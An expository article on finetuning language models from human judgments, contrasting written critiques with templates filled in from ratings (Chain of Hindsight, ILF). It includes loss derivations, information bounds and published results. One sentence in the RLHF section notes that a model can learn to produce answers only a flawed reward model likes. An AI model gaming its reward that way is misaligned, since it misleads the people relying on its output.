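# Written human critiques versus feedback templates made from ratings in language model finetuning

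## What separates a feedback template from a written critique?

A language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, where it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining yields a program that can continue almost any document, but nothing in it favors an accurate answer over a glib one. Developers therefore add finetuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised finetuning, the plainest kind, the data are example answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and training lowers the loss

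$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The example answers become more probable, and so, with luck, do answers like them.

People can also judge what a model has already produced. A rating is a person's score for one answer or their choice between two, which is also called a comparison. The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect many comparisons and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how good an answer is as a single number. Then they adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model.

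A judgment can also reach training as words, in two quite different ways. A person can write a critique, which is free-form text about what is wrong or right with one answer. Or a program can use ratings to place answers into a feedback template, which is a sentence fixed in advance, such as "a good summary is: ...". Researchers have called both "natural language feedback", which makes the literature easy to misread.

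Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, chose templates over written critiques. Their method, Chain of Hindsight (CoH), finetunes a model on sequences of worse and better answers joined by templates. They write that they "opted for templated feedback generated from ratings rather than open-ended feedback", though they say it would be possible "in theory" to get open-ended feedback from humans in the loop, who judge a model's outputs during training so that their feedback is used in its next update. They don't explain the choice, but the most likely reason is that their data had no critiques. They used three existing datasets, including WebGPT with its 19,578 comparisons, and as they describe them, all three contain people's choices between answers but no critiques.

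### One flawed summary

Much of the research on this subject uses summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. In one post that Liu and colleagues reprint, the writer has just come out of a relationship that began when they had barely turned 16. They have never been single as an adult, now have a demanding job, don't know how to flirt or date, and want advice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote that "Someone is struggling after coming out of a long-term relationship" and that the relationship started at 16. This summary is true but omits the request for advice. After CoH finetuning, the same model produced a fuller summary that includes the request, the confusion about adult single life and the wish not to be completely alone.

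Suppose an annotator compares the short summary with the fuller one. (The paper prints both as samples, without ratings.) Liu and colleagues told their evaluators that a summary with good coverage matches the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice, so the annotator should choose the fuller one. Clicking on it adds one record to the dataset, in effect "fuller over short".

A program can now pick a template from the list in the paper, say "a bad summary is: {negative} a good summary is: {positive}", and fill the slots:

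> a bad summary is: Someone is struggling after coming out of a long-term relationship ... a good summary is: A person is seeking advice after coming out of a long-term relationship ...

"Bad" here means only that the annotator chose the other summary, though it reads like an opinion about the short one. The program could have produced the same text if the annotator had thought both summaries were excellent and only slightly preferred the other.

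For critiques, the main point of reference is the work of Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, who introduced Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), a method that rewrites answers in the light of critiques and then finetunes on the best rewrites. They asked annotators for the single most important shortcoming of a summary, in as few words as possible. An annotator following that instruction might write of the short summary:

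> The summary doesn't mention that the writer has never been single as an adult and is asking how to start dating.

A person who had never seen the post could improve the summary from that one-sentence critique alone. With the filled-in template, they would have to work out what made the fuller summary better. The two summaries differ in length, level of detail, and the mention of advice, and the rating doesn't show which difference mattered.

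Real critiques can be much more complicated. The pilot study *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) includes one about a summary in which the author asks whether she should confront her "committed boyfriend" over a visit to an old flame. The critique recommends dropping the word "committed", "since that isn't emphasized in the text", and adding when the visit supposedly took place, that the boyfriend denied it while both were drunk, and that he has lied before. Choosing between two summaries could not convey the objection to "committed".

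### Form and timing are separate choices

The phrase "open-ended feedback from humans in the loop" combines two properties that need not occur together. "Open-ended" describes the form of the feedback, which is free rather than fixed in advance. "In the loop" describes its timing, meaning that people respond to outputs of the model being trained, rather than giving feedback beforehand on whatever outputs were available.

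A definition in a 2023 survey helps to keep them apart. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, treat human feedback as a function

$$h : X \times Y_1 \times \cdots \times Y_n \to F,$$

which takes an input and one or more outputs and returns some feedback. The form is the choice of the set $F$. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, $F$ is $\{0,1\}$; for a ranking it is the set of orderings of $n$ items; for a critique it is the set of all strings of text. The timing is a matter of where the outputs $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ come from, and the definition leaves that open. (It also pretends that there is one function. As the survey concedes, different people often give different, even contradictory, feedback on the same output.)

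Feedback can have a fixed or free form, and people can give it beforehand or on the current model's outputs. All four combinations exist. CoH uses a fixed form and ratings collected beforehand. Liu and colleagues leave "online preference learning", which would change the timing but not the form, to future work. Fernandes and colleagues cite examples of fixed-form feedback on the current model, including summarization studies from 2019 and 2020 in which people ranked alternative summaries from the system being improved. As an algorithm, ILF combines free-form feedback with current outputs. The model writes a summary, a person critiques it, finetuning on a rewrite updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

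The main ILF experiment, however, had only one round, and the annotators never saw output from the model that learned from their critiques. Scheurer and colleagues collected critiques of summaries by text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions. OpenAI did not let outside users finetune that version, so the researchers trained the original GPT-3 instead. The best-known experiment on critiques therefore used free-form feedback collected beforehand, which makes it much closer to the CoH setup than the phrase "humans in the loop" suggests.

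If a team replaces ratings of old outputs with written critiques of new ones and the model improves, the improvement may come from the written comments or from people now looking at mistakes the current model makes. Ratings of the new outputs would also have directed attention to those mistakes.

### Forms in between

Feedback can range from a single click to a written paragraph, with several formats in between. Attribute scores are the closest to a simple rating. The annotator gives several numbers instead of one, each with a fixed meaning. The short summary about the ended relationship might get full marks for accuracy and coherence and two out of five for coverage. A reader could tell from these scores that the summary leaves something out, but not which fact is missing. Fernandes and colleagues give a similar example, a summary of a text on artificial intelligence that leaves out half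 the point. It gets 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, while the corresponding critique is "Misses the ethical concerns."

The next step is to mark where the fault lies. Translation professionals already do this under a standard called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, underlining the wrong words and giving each error a type and a severity. The survey's example is a Portuguese sentence about the best food in the world, translated into English as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The word "worst" is a major accuracy error and "are" is a minor fluency error. A single score of 0.7 for the sentence would hide that distinction. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu and Hu, 2023) brought the idea to language model training. Annotators marked stretches of an answer as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and others as factually wrong, and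 a separate reward model learned each category.

But spans can't mark an omission, like the one in the short summary, because there is no text to underline. Wu and Hu faced the same problem, so their category for incomplete information gets one reward for the whole response, while the others get one per sentence or part of a sentence. Omissions are the usual problem in summaries. In the ILF data, 77% of critiques concerned coverage, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence.

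A rubric, a list of written criteria against which a person or a model grades an answer, can resemble either a template or a critique. If the same list applies to every summary ("Is it accurate?", "Does it serve the purpose of the post?"), it is a set of attribute scores with longer labels. If someone writes the list for one post ("Does the summary mention that the writer wants dating advice?"), it contains most of a critique, though its author wrote it without looking at any particular answer. Either way, often only the grader sees the text, not the model being finetuned. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) groups detailed rubrics with reward functions as ways to produce a scalar (a single number), and proposes training directly on the verbal feedback instead.

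An annotator can also go further than a critique by correcting the answer or writing an ideal one from scratch. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe text feedback as richer than a scalar reward and cheaper than a full demonstration.

Scheurer and colleagues collected several of these forms of feedback from the same person. For each Reddit post, one annotator chose between two summaries, wrote a critique of a third, ticked a box for the critique's category (coverage, accuracy, coherence or other), noted whether the summary had another important fault, and wrote an ideal summary. Annotators were not allowed to name the category explicitly in the critique. The comparison and the critique concern different summaries, so even this dataset doesn't contain a rating and a critique of the same answer.

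### How many bits a judgment can carry

The usual case for critiques is that they hold more information, and for once the claim has a precise version. Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ and $b$ two answers, and $Q$ everything a perfect judge would know about their quality: which is better, by how much, and why. Let $R$ be the annotator's choice. The mutual information $I(Q;R)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Q$. It can't exceed the entropy of $R$, which is the uncertainty about the choice itself, and a choice between two options has an entropy of at most one bit:

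$$I(Q;R \mid x,a,b) \;\le\; H(R \mid x,a,b) \;\le\; \log_2 2 = 1.$$

In practice a comparison falls well short of that. On a sample of ten posts, the annotators of Scheurer and colleagues agreed with the researchers' own choices 81% of the time and with each other 70% of the time. The two figures fit a simple model in which every annotator picks the truly better summary with probability 0.81 and errs independently of the others, since two such annotators would agree in $0.81^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 69\%$ of cases. Under that model a comparison between two evenly matched summaries delivers

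$$1 - \left(0.81\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.81} + 0.19\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.19}\right) \approx 0.3 \text{ bits}.$$

The 0.3 figure is only a rough estimate, because it is based on just ten posts and annotators surely make fewer mistakes when one item in a pair is clearly better than when the two are close.

Now the template. Let $T$ be the filled-in text, and let $U$ be the random draw that picks one template from the list. The program computes $T$ from the answers, the rating and $U$, and since $U$ has nothing to do with quality, everything $T$ holds about $Q$ beyond the answers themselves has to pass through $R$. The data-processing inequality is the theorem for this situation: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Hence

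$$I(Q;T \mid x,a,b) \;\le\; I(Q;R \mid x,a,b).$$

Liu and colleagues describe CoH as turning preferences into "rich and detailed feedback". That can't be right about the annotator's contribution, because the template's sentence, though longer than the rating it was made from, contains no more of the annotator's judgment.

The argument depends on the template being drawn at random. If a person read the short summary and chose the template "this summary leaves out important information: ...", the choice would be a judgment, and $T$ could contain information beyond the rating. The chosen template would be the tick box from the ILF study written as a sentence, which is another of the intermediate forms.

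A form of feedback with $k$ possible records can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits per record. The example records below are invented. The figure for spans assumes one marked run of words in a 16-word summary, and the figure for critiques assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Form | Possible record for the short summary | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the fuller summary is better | 1 |
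| One score out of five | 3 | 2.3 |
| One of four fault categories | coverage | 2 |
| Three attribute scores out of five | accuracy 5, coherence 5, coverage 2 | 7 |
| Rubric of ten yes-or-no items | six items met | 10, or 3.5 for the total alone |
| One error span, three categories | nothing to mark | 8.7 |
| Critique of 20 tokens | no mention of the request for dating advice | about 310 |

The last figure is no typo, and it is also close to meaningless. Twenty tokens (critiques in the ILF data averaged 20.4) can spell out an astronomical number of strings, but most of the variation among them has no bearing on how good the summary is. The entropy of a critique $C$ splits into two parts,

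$$H(C) = I(Q;C) + H(C \mid Q),$$

with everything conditional on the prompt and the answer under review. The second part is what remains uncertain about the critique once the quality is known: the annotator's phrasing, mood, typos and pet peeves. Only the first part can help. A critique that reads "needs work" has a bit or so of it, and one that names the missing request for advice has more, but nobody can read the amount off the length of the text. Even a tidy form falls short of its ceiling. The tick box with four categories could carry 2 bits, but because more than three quarters of the ticks went to coverage, the proportions in the ILF data work out at 1.04.

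So there is no low limit on how much information a critique can carry, though any given critique may carry little. This argument also considers only one judgment at a time. Bits from many comparisons add up, and the ILF annotators took about three times as long to write a critique as to make a comparison.

With those caveats, the argument has held up. Scheurer and colleagues made it about comparisons in their 2022 pilot, saying that each evaluation provides little information. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) specifies that comparisons omit the degree of the preference and the reasons behind it, even when annotators rank more than two answers. By 2026 the criticism had extended to the automatic checkers that grade answers in mathematics and programming. Song and colleagues put the signal at a single bit per rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a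 task. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the scalar reward as an information bottleneck and contrasts it with feedback that also reveals what went wrong. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that textual feedback is often available where training uses only the numerical reward.

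### What the wording can still do

The inequality means that a template such as "a good summary is" contains no more information about quality than the rating it was made from, but a pretrained model can make more of the template because it brings knowledge of its own. If preferred summaries are marked with an arbitrary symbol such as 1, the model has to learn what the symbol means from the rated examples alone. The model already associates the words "good summary" with certain kinds of text from pretraining, and the template connects the annotator's rating to that knowledge. Liu and colleagues give this rationale for turning feedback into sentences, and their evaluators slightly preferred the version with task-specific wording to one with bare labels.

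An appendix on reward models in the ILF study contains a cleaner test of the idea. Scheurer and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 5,000 comparisons. One version output a scalar, as reward models normally do. The other answered "Yes" or "No" to a written question about whether the text was an excellent summary. The Yes/No version predicted human preferences on held-out pairs 73.4% of the time, and the scalar version 71.8%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is a hint at most, because each figure has a standard error of about two points and the two versions also used different loss functions.

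A template's wording can also misrepresent the rating. One of the dialogue templates in CoH labels the preferred conversation "a respectful and unbiased assistant" and the other "a disrespectful and biased assistant", but the rating records only which conversation someone preferred. If the rejected conversation was merely less helpful, the template adds a charge of disrespect and bias that no annotator made. Three of the 24 templates that Liu and colleagues list also have their slots the wrong way round, as in "bad: {positive} good: {negative}". These may well be misprints in the paper that never reached the training data. If they did reach it, no information was lost, because each of these wordings is always backwards and a learner could in principle work that out. But they would break the link to the ordinary meaning of "good" and "bad", and that link is the only advantage a template has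 over the bare rating.

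## How does a model learn from templates filled in from ratings?

Chain of Hindsight lets a model learn from bad answers as well as good ones, because the template puts a label in front of each. To get an answer, developers write the label for good answers and let the model continue. The method uses the same objective as pretraining and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning.

### From two rated answers to one training sequence

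Liu and colleagues start with a pretrained model and a collection of answers that people have already rated. At each training step, the program picks a random batch of answers, picks a template at random, fills it in according to the ratings and updates the model on the resulting text. The paper lists 24 templates: eight for summaries, four for dialogue and twelve for any task. These are five of them:

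| Task | Template |
|---|---|
| Summaries | a good summary is: {positive} a worse summary is: {negative} |
| Summaries | give me a bad summary: {negative} give me a better summary: {positive} |
| Any | a bad answer is: {negative} a good answer is: {positive} |
| Any | good: {positive} worse: {negative} |
| Dialogue | you are an unhelpful assistant: {positive} you are a helpful assistant: {negative} |

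The last row is one of the three with apparently swapped slots.

One of the paper's own examples is a request to explain neural networks to a child. Suppose an annotator preferred an answer about a robot brain to one about applications. With the third template and two invented answers, the whole training sequence is:

> How would you explain neural networks to a child? a bad answer is: Neural networks are used in phones and cars. a good answer is: A neural network is like a robot brain that learns by looking at lots of examples.

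Only the two answers count toward the loss. The model reads the question and the labels, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. Otherwise it would learn to write labels itself, and might finish one answer, add "a good answer is:" and start another. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the sequence, and $m_i$ is 1 for a token inside an answer and 0 for any other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoH}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

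(The paper prints the indicator $m_i$ inside a product under the logarithm, which would mean taking the log of zero at every label token. The sum is surely what Liu and colleagues meant.) For the sequence above, with question $x$, worse answer $b$ and better answer $a$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(b \mid x, \text{bad}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a \mid x, \text{bad}, b, \text{good}).$$

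The first part trains the model to write a bad answer after the bad label, and the second trains it to write a better answer after reading a worse one.

It isn't entirely clear whether the model learns from both answers in a sequence or only the last. Liu and colleagues write that the model has to predict all the tokens in the answers, but also that they average the loss over the last answer, which would leave out the first. This matters because the finished model gets the good label right after the question, with no worse answer in between. Sequences that begin with the good label train the model for that situation, but only if the loss includes the first answer. The code that Liu and colleagues released also builds sequences with a single labeled answer, so the model should get some training on this in either case.

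The two answers in a pair are often very similar, so a model could predict much of the better answer by copying from the worse one before it, without learning anything about the task. Liu and colleagues discourage this by hiding a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. The effect is mild, since even at 5% about 19 out of 20 tokens remain available to copy.

Finetuning on a narrow dataset can also weaken a model's general language ability. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a second term to the loss that raises the probability the model gives to ordinary documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each update uses a batch of 512 feedback examples and 2,048 pretraining examples. They added the same term to every method they compared with CoH.

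When the finished model answers new prompts, the developers add a short positive cue. The cue is "Good" in the paper's method section, "A helpful answer" in its introduction, and "An helpful answer:" in the code. The exact wording presumably matters little as long as training paired it, or something close to it, with preferred answers.

### How far can a label move a model?

A little probability theory shows what to expect from this kind of training. Suppose that both answers in every pair come from the same source, which produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so half of all answers get the good label. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits the labeled answers perfectly will respond to the good label with

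$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{1/2} \;\le\; 2\, q(y \mid x).$$

No answer can become more than twice as likely as it was in the data. If one summary in ten is excellent, and excellent summaries beat all ordinary ones, the model will write an excellent summary 19% of the time. (It falls just short of 20% because two excellent summaries sometimes meet, and one has to lose.)

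Supervised finetuning on the winners alone has the same target, so with unlimited data and a perfect learner the labels would add nothing. In practice they might help, because the rejected answers are extra text of the right kind and the contrast may show the model what annotators care about. They might also hurt, because if the label has too little effect on the model's output, the model will write a mixture of winners and losers, which is worse than if it had trained only on the winners.

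RLHF has no such ceiling. In its standard form it aims for a distribution proportional to

$$p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model near its starting point. As $\beta$ shrinks, the answers with the highest scores take over completely. This is what developers want if the reward model is right. If it is wrong, the model will become very good at producing answers that only the reward model likes.

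The chain in Chain of Hindsight offers a way past the factor of two, at least on paper. After a question and a rejected answer $b$, the perfect learner writes answer $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid x,\, b \text{ rejected}) = \frac{q(a \mid x)\, P(a \succ b)}{\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\, P(y \succ b)},$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the chance that annotators prefer $a$ to $b$. The denominator is the chance that a random answer beats $b$. If $b$ is so good that only one answer in ten beats it, a better answer can become up to ten times as likely. One could thus give the model a strong draft, call it "bad" and ask for something good. Strong answers seldom lose, though, so the training data would contain few examples of this, and in ordinary use CoH gets no draft at all.

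In an experiment close to this idea, Liu and colleagues asked each model for a summary, then for a better and more accurate one, then for another improvement. Each request for an improvement included the model's previous summary. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The CoH model's second and third attempts improved on its first, while the RLHF model's did not. The comparison is a little unfair, because CoH training consists largely of seeing one answer followed by a better one, and ordinary RLHF contains nothing like it. But the result does suggest that the CoH model had learned something about how the two answers relate, beyond a general style for "good".

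### Results on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-J and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They trained on three datasets together, drawing from each in proportion to its size. WebGPT contains pairs of answers to questions, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset contains pairs of conversations between a person and a language model, and OpenAI's dataset contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

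For the main evaluation they hired 75 people who were proficient in English. Each saw one output from CoH and one from another method, and picked the better one or declared a tie, judging summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogue on helpfulness and harmlessness. The averages were:

| CoH against | CoH preferred | Other preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, summaries | 57.5% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
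| Supervised finetuning, summaries | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Conditional finetuning, summaries | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Finetuning with unlikelihood, summaries | 61.7% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| RLHF, summaries | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |
| RLHF, dialogue | 36.9% | 23.4% | about 40% |

The main result is that CoH beat RLHF. On summaries, its lead was largest for coverage (49.2% to 28.9%) and smallest for accuracy (38.7% to 31.8%). CoH also scored highest on ROUGE, followed by RLHF.

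But the RLHF baseline looks weak. CoH led it by 14.5 points on summaries and led plain supervised finetuning by 15.8. If the two margins are comparable, RLHF improved the summaries very little over supervised finetuning. Liu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and say they tuned it for the best possible results. However, PPO is notoriously hard to get right. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why PPO does so poorly in academic comparisons when commercial systems rely on it. After working out which training details matter most, they found that PPO could surpass the other methods in every test they ran, from dialogue to programming. The 2023 comparison therefore shows only that CoH beat one research group's implementation of RLHF.

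Unlikelihood training finetunes the model on preferred answers as usual but also lowers the probability of rejected ones. It did about as badly against CoH as the pretrained model with no finetuning. Rejected summaries are mostly fluent English about the right post, so lowering their probability probably damages abilities the model needs. When those summaries are labeled instead, the model can learn from them without losing its ability to write.

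Conditional finetuning is the method most similar to CoH. It also puts a label before each answer, but it trains on one answer at a time, and Liu and colleagues say the main difference is that CoH trains on a sequence of several answers. CoH's lead of 42.3% to 29.6% is thus the best evidence that the chain itself has an effect. The result is slightly puzzling because the CoH model saw no worse answer during evaluation, so the chain can only have helped through what the model learned from it during finetuning. One possible mechanism, which nobody seems to have tested, is the copying that Liu and colleagues tried to discourage. If the model can copy the shared parts of the second answer from the first, most of the remaining loss falls on the places where the two differ, and the annotator's preference must come from those differences.

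The dialogue results have a separate limitation because Liu and colleagues didn't test the models in live conversations, which would have cost too much. They instead took preferred conversations from the dataset and replaced each of the assistant's replies with one from the model under test, leaving the person's messages unchanged. From the second exchange on, the person is therefore responding to things the new model never wrote, and the test doesn't reward a model that would have taken the conversation in a different direction.

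On the summary task, Liu and colleagues found that CoH did slightly worse than supervised finetuning with small models, but did better as the models grew. This would be expected if small models don't follow the label reliably. They would have learned to write both preferred and rejected kinds of summary, and would sometimes produce the rejected kind, whereas supervised finetuning trained them only on preferred summaries.

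Liu and colleagues also tested for side effects on a set of standard benchmarks, from reading comprehension to science questions. CoH raised GPT-J's average score from 40.60 to 40.95 when the prompt contained no examples, and by about 0.6 points when it contained examples. They contrast this with a decline after supervised finetuning, but their table barely supports the contrast. The supervised model's average fell by 0.06 points with no examples, stayed the same with one and rose by 0.21 with several.

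The other test compared CoH with Koala, a model finetuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. These were of much higher quality than the answers in the open datasets. CoH, using only the open datasets, matched Koala in human judgments, while supervised and conditional finetuning on the same data did much worse. Adding the ChatGPT conversations to the CoH data improved the model slightly.

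### Did the wording of the templates matter?

In a small experiment, the one most relevant to critiques, Liu and colleagues trained one model with the varied, task-specific templates and another with bare binary labels, then asked people to compare the outputs. The judges declared a tie in 74.3% of cases, preferred the model trained with templates in 15.1%, and preferred the one trained with binary labels in 10.6%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 14.1% and 11.6% for the two preferences. Both pairs add up to 25.7%, so there is no way to tell which is right.

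The discrepancy between the table and the text is small in absolute terms but large compared with the effect. If each judgment were independent, it would take roughly 490 judgments with the table's split to rule out, at the usual 5% level, that the judges had no real preference, and about 1,600 with the text's split. In either case, a typical reader couldn't tell the two models' outputs apart.

The wording probably matters so little for several reasons. Both models learned from the same ratings, and the templates can't add to what the annotators expressed. With tens of thousands of comparisons, a model can also learn what an arbitrary label means, even if a descriptive one like "a good summary" helps at first. Liu and colleagues also write that they used the richer phrases only in training and simple positive tokens at inference, so the outputs wouldn't show whether a model had learned a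 difference between "helpful" and "respectful and unbiased". When they simplified the templates in the released code in March 2023, they reported similar performance.

This experiment can't show that language feedback adds little to ratings. Liu and colleagues call the templates natural language feedback, but neither model was trained on comments about what was wrong with a particular answer. Testing the value of critiques would require keeping the answers and the training method fixed and replacing the templates with comments that people wrote about those answers.

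An independent study from the same year supports the narrower conclusion about wording. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, Xue, Wang and Ji (2023) compared hand-written phrases with soft prompts, which are strings of trainable vectors that replace words at the model's input. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and started the vectors from the words "good" and "bad". When they trained 50 of these vectors together with the rest of the model, the two methods performed about equally. A separate reward model scored the soft-prompt version's summaries higher in 35.2% of cases and the phrase version's higher in 35.8%. On dialogue, the figures were 24.7% and 24.4%.

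Xue and colleagues could do better than the phrases by training the label first, with the language model frozen, and only then training everything together. In their strongest version the "label" is no longer text at all but a small set of adjustments to the model's weights, one set for preferred answers and one for rejected ones. It beat the phrases by 47.6% to 29.8% on dialogue and by 49.8% to 42.1% on summaries. So whatever a phrase such as "A good summary is" brings with it from pretraining, a label that training has tuned for the purpose can do more, at least in a model this small. (A single trainable vector did terribly on summaries, losing 87.5% of comparisons, but its outputs had so little in common with the reference summaries that the training had probably just failed.)

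### Later comparisons on the same kind of ratings

By mid-2023, CoH had a new competitor, direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains directly on comparisons but has no labels. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. In theory, it reaches the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. It therefore isn't subject to the factor of two.

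Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, finetuned LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on the Helpful-Harmless dataset with several methods, including one of their own. They scored the outputs with a reward model that had taken no part in the training:

| Method | All prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 38.94 | 51.16 |
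| CoH | 45.00 | 45.47 |
| Supervised finetuning | 48.83 | 55.96 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 55.05 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 54.43 |
| Their own method | 55.35 | 62.96 |

CoH came last among the finetuned models, and on the harmlessness prompts it scored below the model with no finetuning. Supervised finetuning on the preferred replies from the same data raised the score, so poor training data can't be the whole explanation. The most likely cause is that CoH also trains on the rejected replies, many of them harmful, and the label apparently didn't stop the model from giving similar answers.

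This contradicts the original results, where CoH beat supervised finetuning with a slightly smaller model, so size can't account for the difference. One study used people as judges, and the other used a reward model. Song, Yu and colleagues were also using CoH as a baseline for a method they wanted to promote, and baselines seldom perform at their best under those conditions. Liu and colleagues had the same incentive with respect to RLHF.

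Other figures from the same experiment fit the probability argument quite well. CoH had the highest overall score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap with reference answers, so it imitated the dataset closely even though it scored lower on the reward model. Its results also depended heavily on the quality of the replies it imitated. When Song, Yu and colleagues added a reply from ChatGPT to each pair, CoH's score rose from 45.00 to 55.58. DPO's score rose by a similar amount, to 64.10, and remained well ahead.

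Xue and colleagues got a more mixed result from GPT-Neo. As scored by their reward model, DPO beat CoH by 48.4% to 39.6% on dialogue, but CoH beat DPO by 50.0% to 46.0% on summaries. The DPO model wrote long summaries that copied much of the post, and at higher sampling temperatures, which make word choice more random, it also made things up. This seems to happen because DPO can move far from its training data. Annotators of the dialogue data tended to prefer longer replies, but such a method can go too far when the task is to be brief. However, Xue and colleagues tested a reduced version of CoH. It used one fixed pair of phrases, and by their equation each answer was conditioned only on the prompt and its own phrase, not on another answer, so they were in effect testing conditional finetuning.

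None of these studies settles how good the full method is, but they make it hard to argue that templates are the best use of a set of comparisons. A team that has only comparisons would have better reasons to start with DPO or carefully tuned RLHF.

Other methods besides CoH train on quality labels, and some use more than two. Quark (2022), as Xue and colleagues describe it, sorts scores from a reward model into several levels and gives each level its own special token. By the same argument as before, with five levels of equal size the top label can make an answer up to five times as likely as it was in the data, instead of twice. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) changes the instruction instead of adding a label. If the instruction asked for a correct answer and the model gave a wrong one, rewriting the instruction to ask for a wrong answer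 makes the pair a valid training example. Liu and colleagues regard this as a special case of CoH with a chain of length one.

In all of these methods, the text before the answer comes from a score or a choice, but the loss doesn't require that. The same masked objective would work if the text between two answers were a person's explanation of what was wrong with the first.

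## How does training on critique-guided rewrites work?

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) uses critiques only before finetuning. A model uses a critique to rewrite an answer, and the training data contain only the prompt and the rewrite. Developers can therefore finetune on the rewrites as they would on answers written by people, and the finetuned model needs no critique to answer new prompts.

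### From a draft to a training example

One round of ILF, as Scheurer and colleagues define it, has five steps:

1. The model in training writes a draft $y_0$ in response to a prompt $x$.
2. A person writes a critique $c$ of the draft.
3. A refining model reads the prompt, the draft and the critique, and writes several refinements.
4. A scorer picks the refinement $y^*$ that best incorporates the critique.
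5. Supervised finetuning on the pairs $(x, y^*)$ updates the model.

Take the short summary about the ended relationship as the draft, with the critique that it leaves out the writer's inexperience of adult single life and the request for dating advice. In the summarization study, the refining model's input consisted of the post, the draft, the critique and an instruction to write an excellent summary that incorporates the feedback. One of its attempts might look like this (the wording is invented):

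> I just left a relationship that started when I was 16, and I've never been single as an adult. How do I learn to date?

If the scorer picks this attempt, the training example is the post followed by the new summary. The example leaves out the shorter version and the critique of it. The model has to learn from many such summaries that a summary should include a post's request for advice.

The scorer was itself a language model, text-davinci-001, with no extra training for the job. Scheurer and colleagues gave it five differently worded questions about each refinement, most of them asking whether the new summary incorporated the feedback. They averaged the probability it assigned to the positive answer and kept the refinement with the highest average. The same model had also written the drafts and the refinements, so the only human contribution to the training data was the critiques. (It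 had to be a large model. In a preliminary test, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly follow a written correction at all.)

### Why the loss is ordinary supervised finetuning

ILF looks like a recipe, but Scheurer and colleagues derive it from a general objective. Suppose $R(x,y)$ measures how good answer $y$ is. They want the model to match a target distribution that gives better answers more probability,

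$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\alpha R(x,y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the target favors quality. The usual measure of how far the model is from this target is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\log p^*(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so it doesn't affect training. The second, with its minus sign, is the loss for supervised finetuning on answers drawn from the target $p^*$. Finetuning on such answers would solve the problem, but sampling them directly would require scoring every possible answer.

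The standard way around this is importance sampling. One draws answers from some other distribution $q$, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The $q$'s cancel, so in principle almost any proposal gives the same loss. In practice there are only a few samples per prompt, and the estimate is poor unless the proposal already resembles the target. The critique enters the derivation here, as a way to build a good proposal:

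$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\,c} p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\; h(c \mid x, y_0)\; p_\psi(y \mid x, y_0, c).$$

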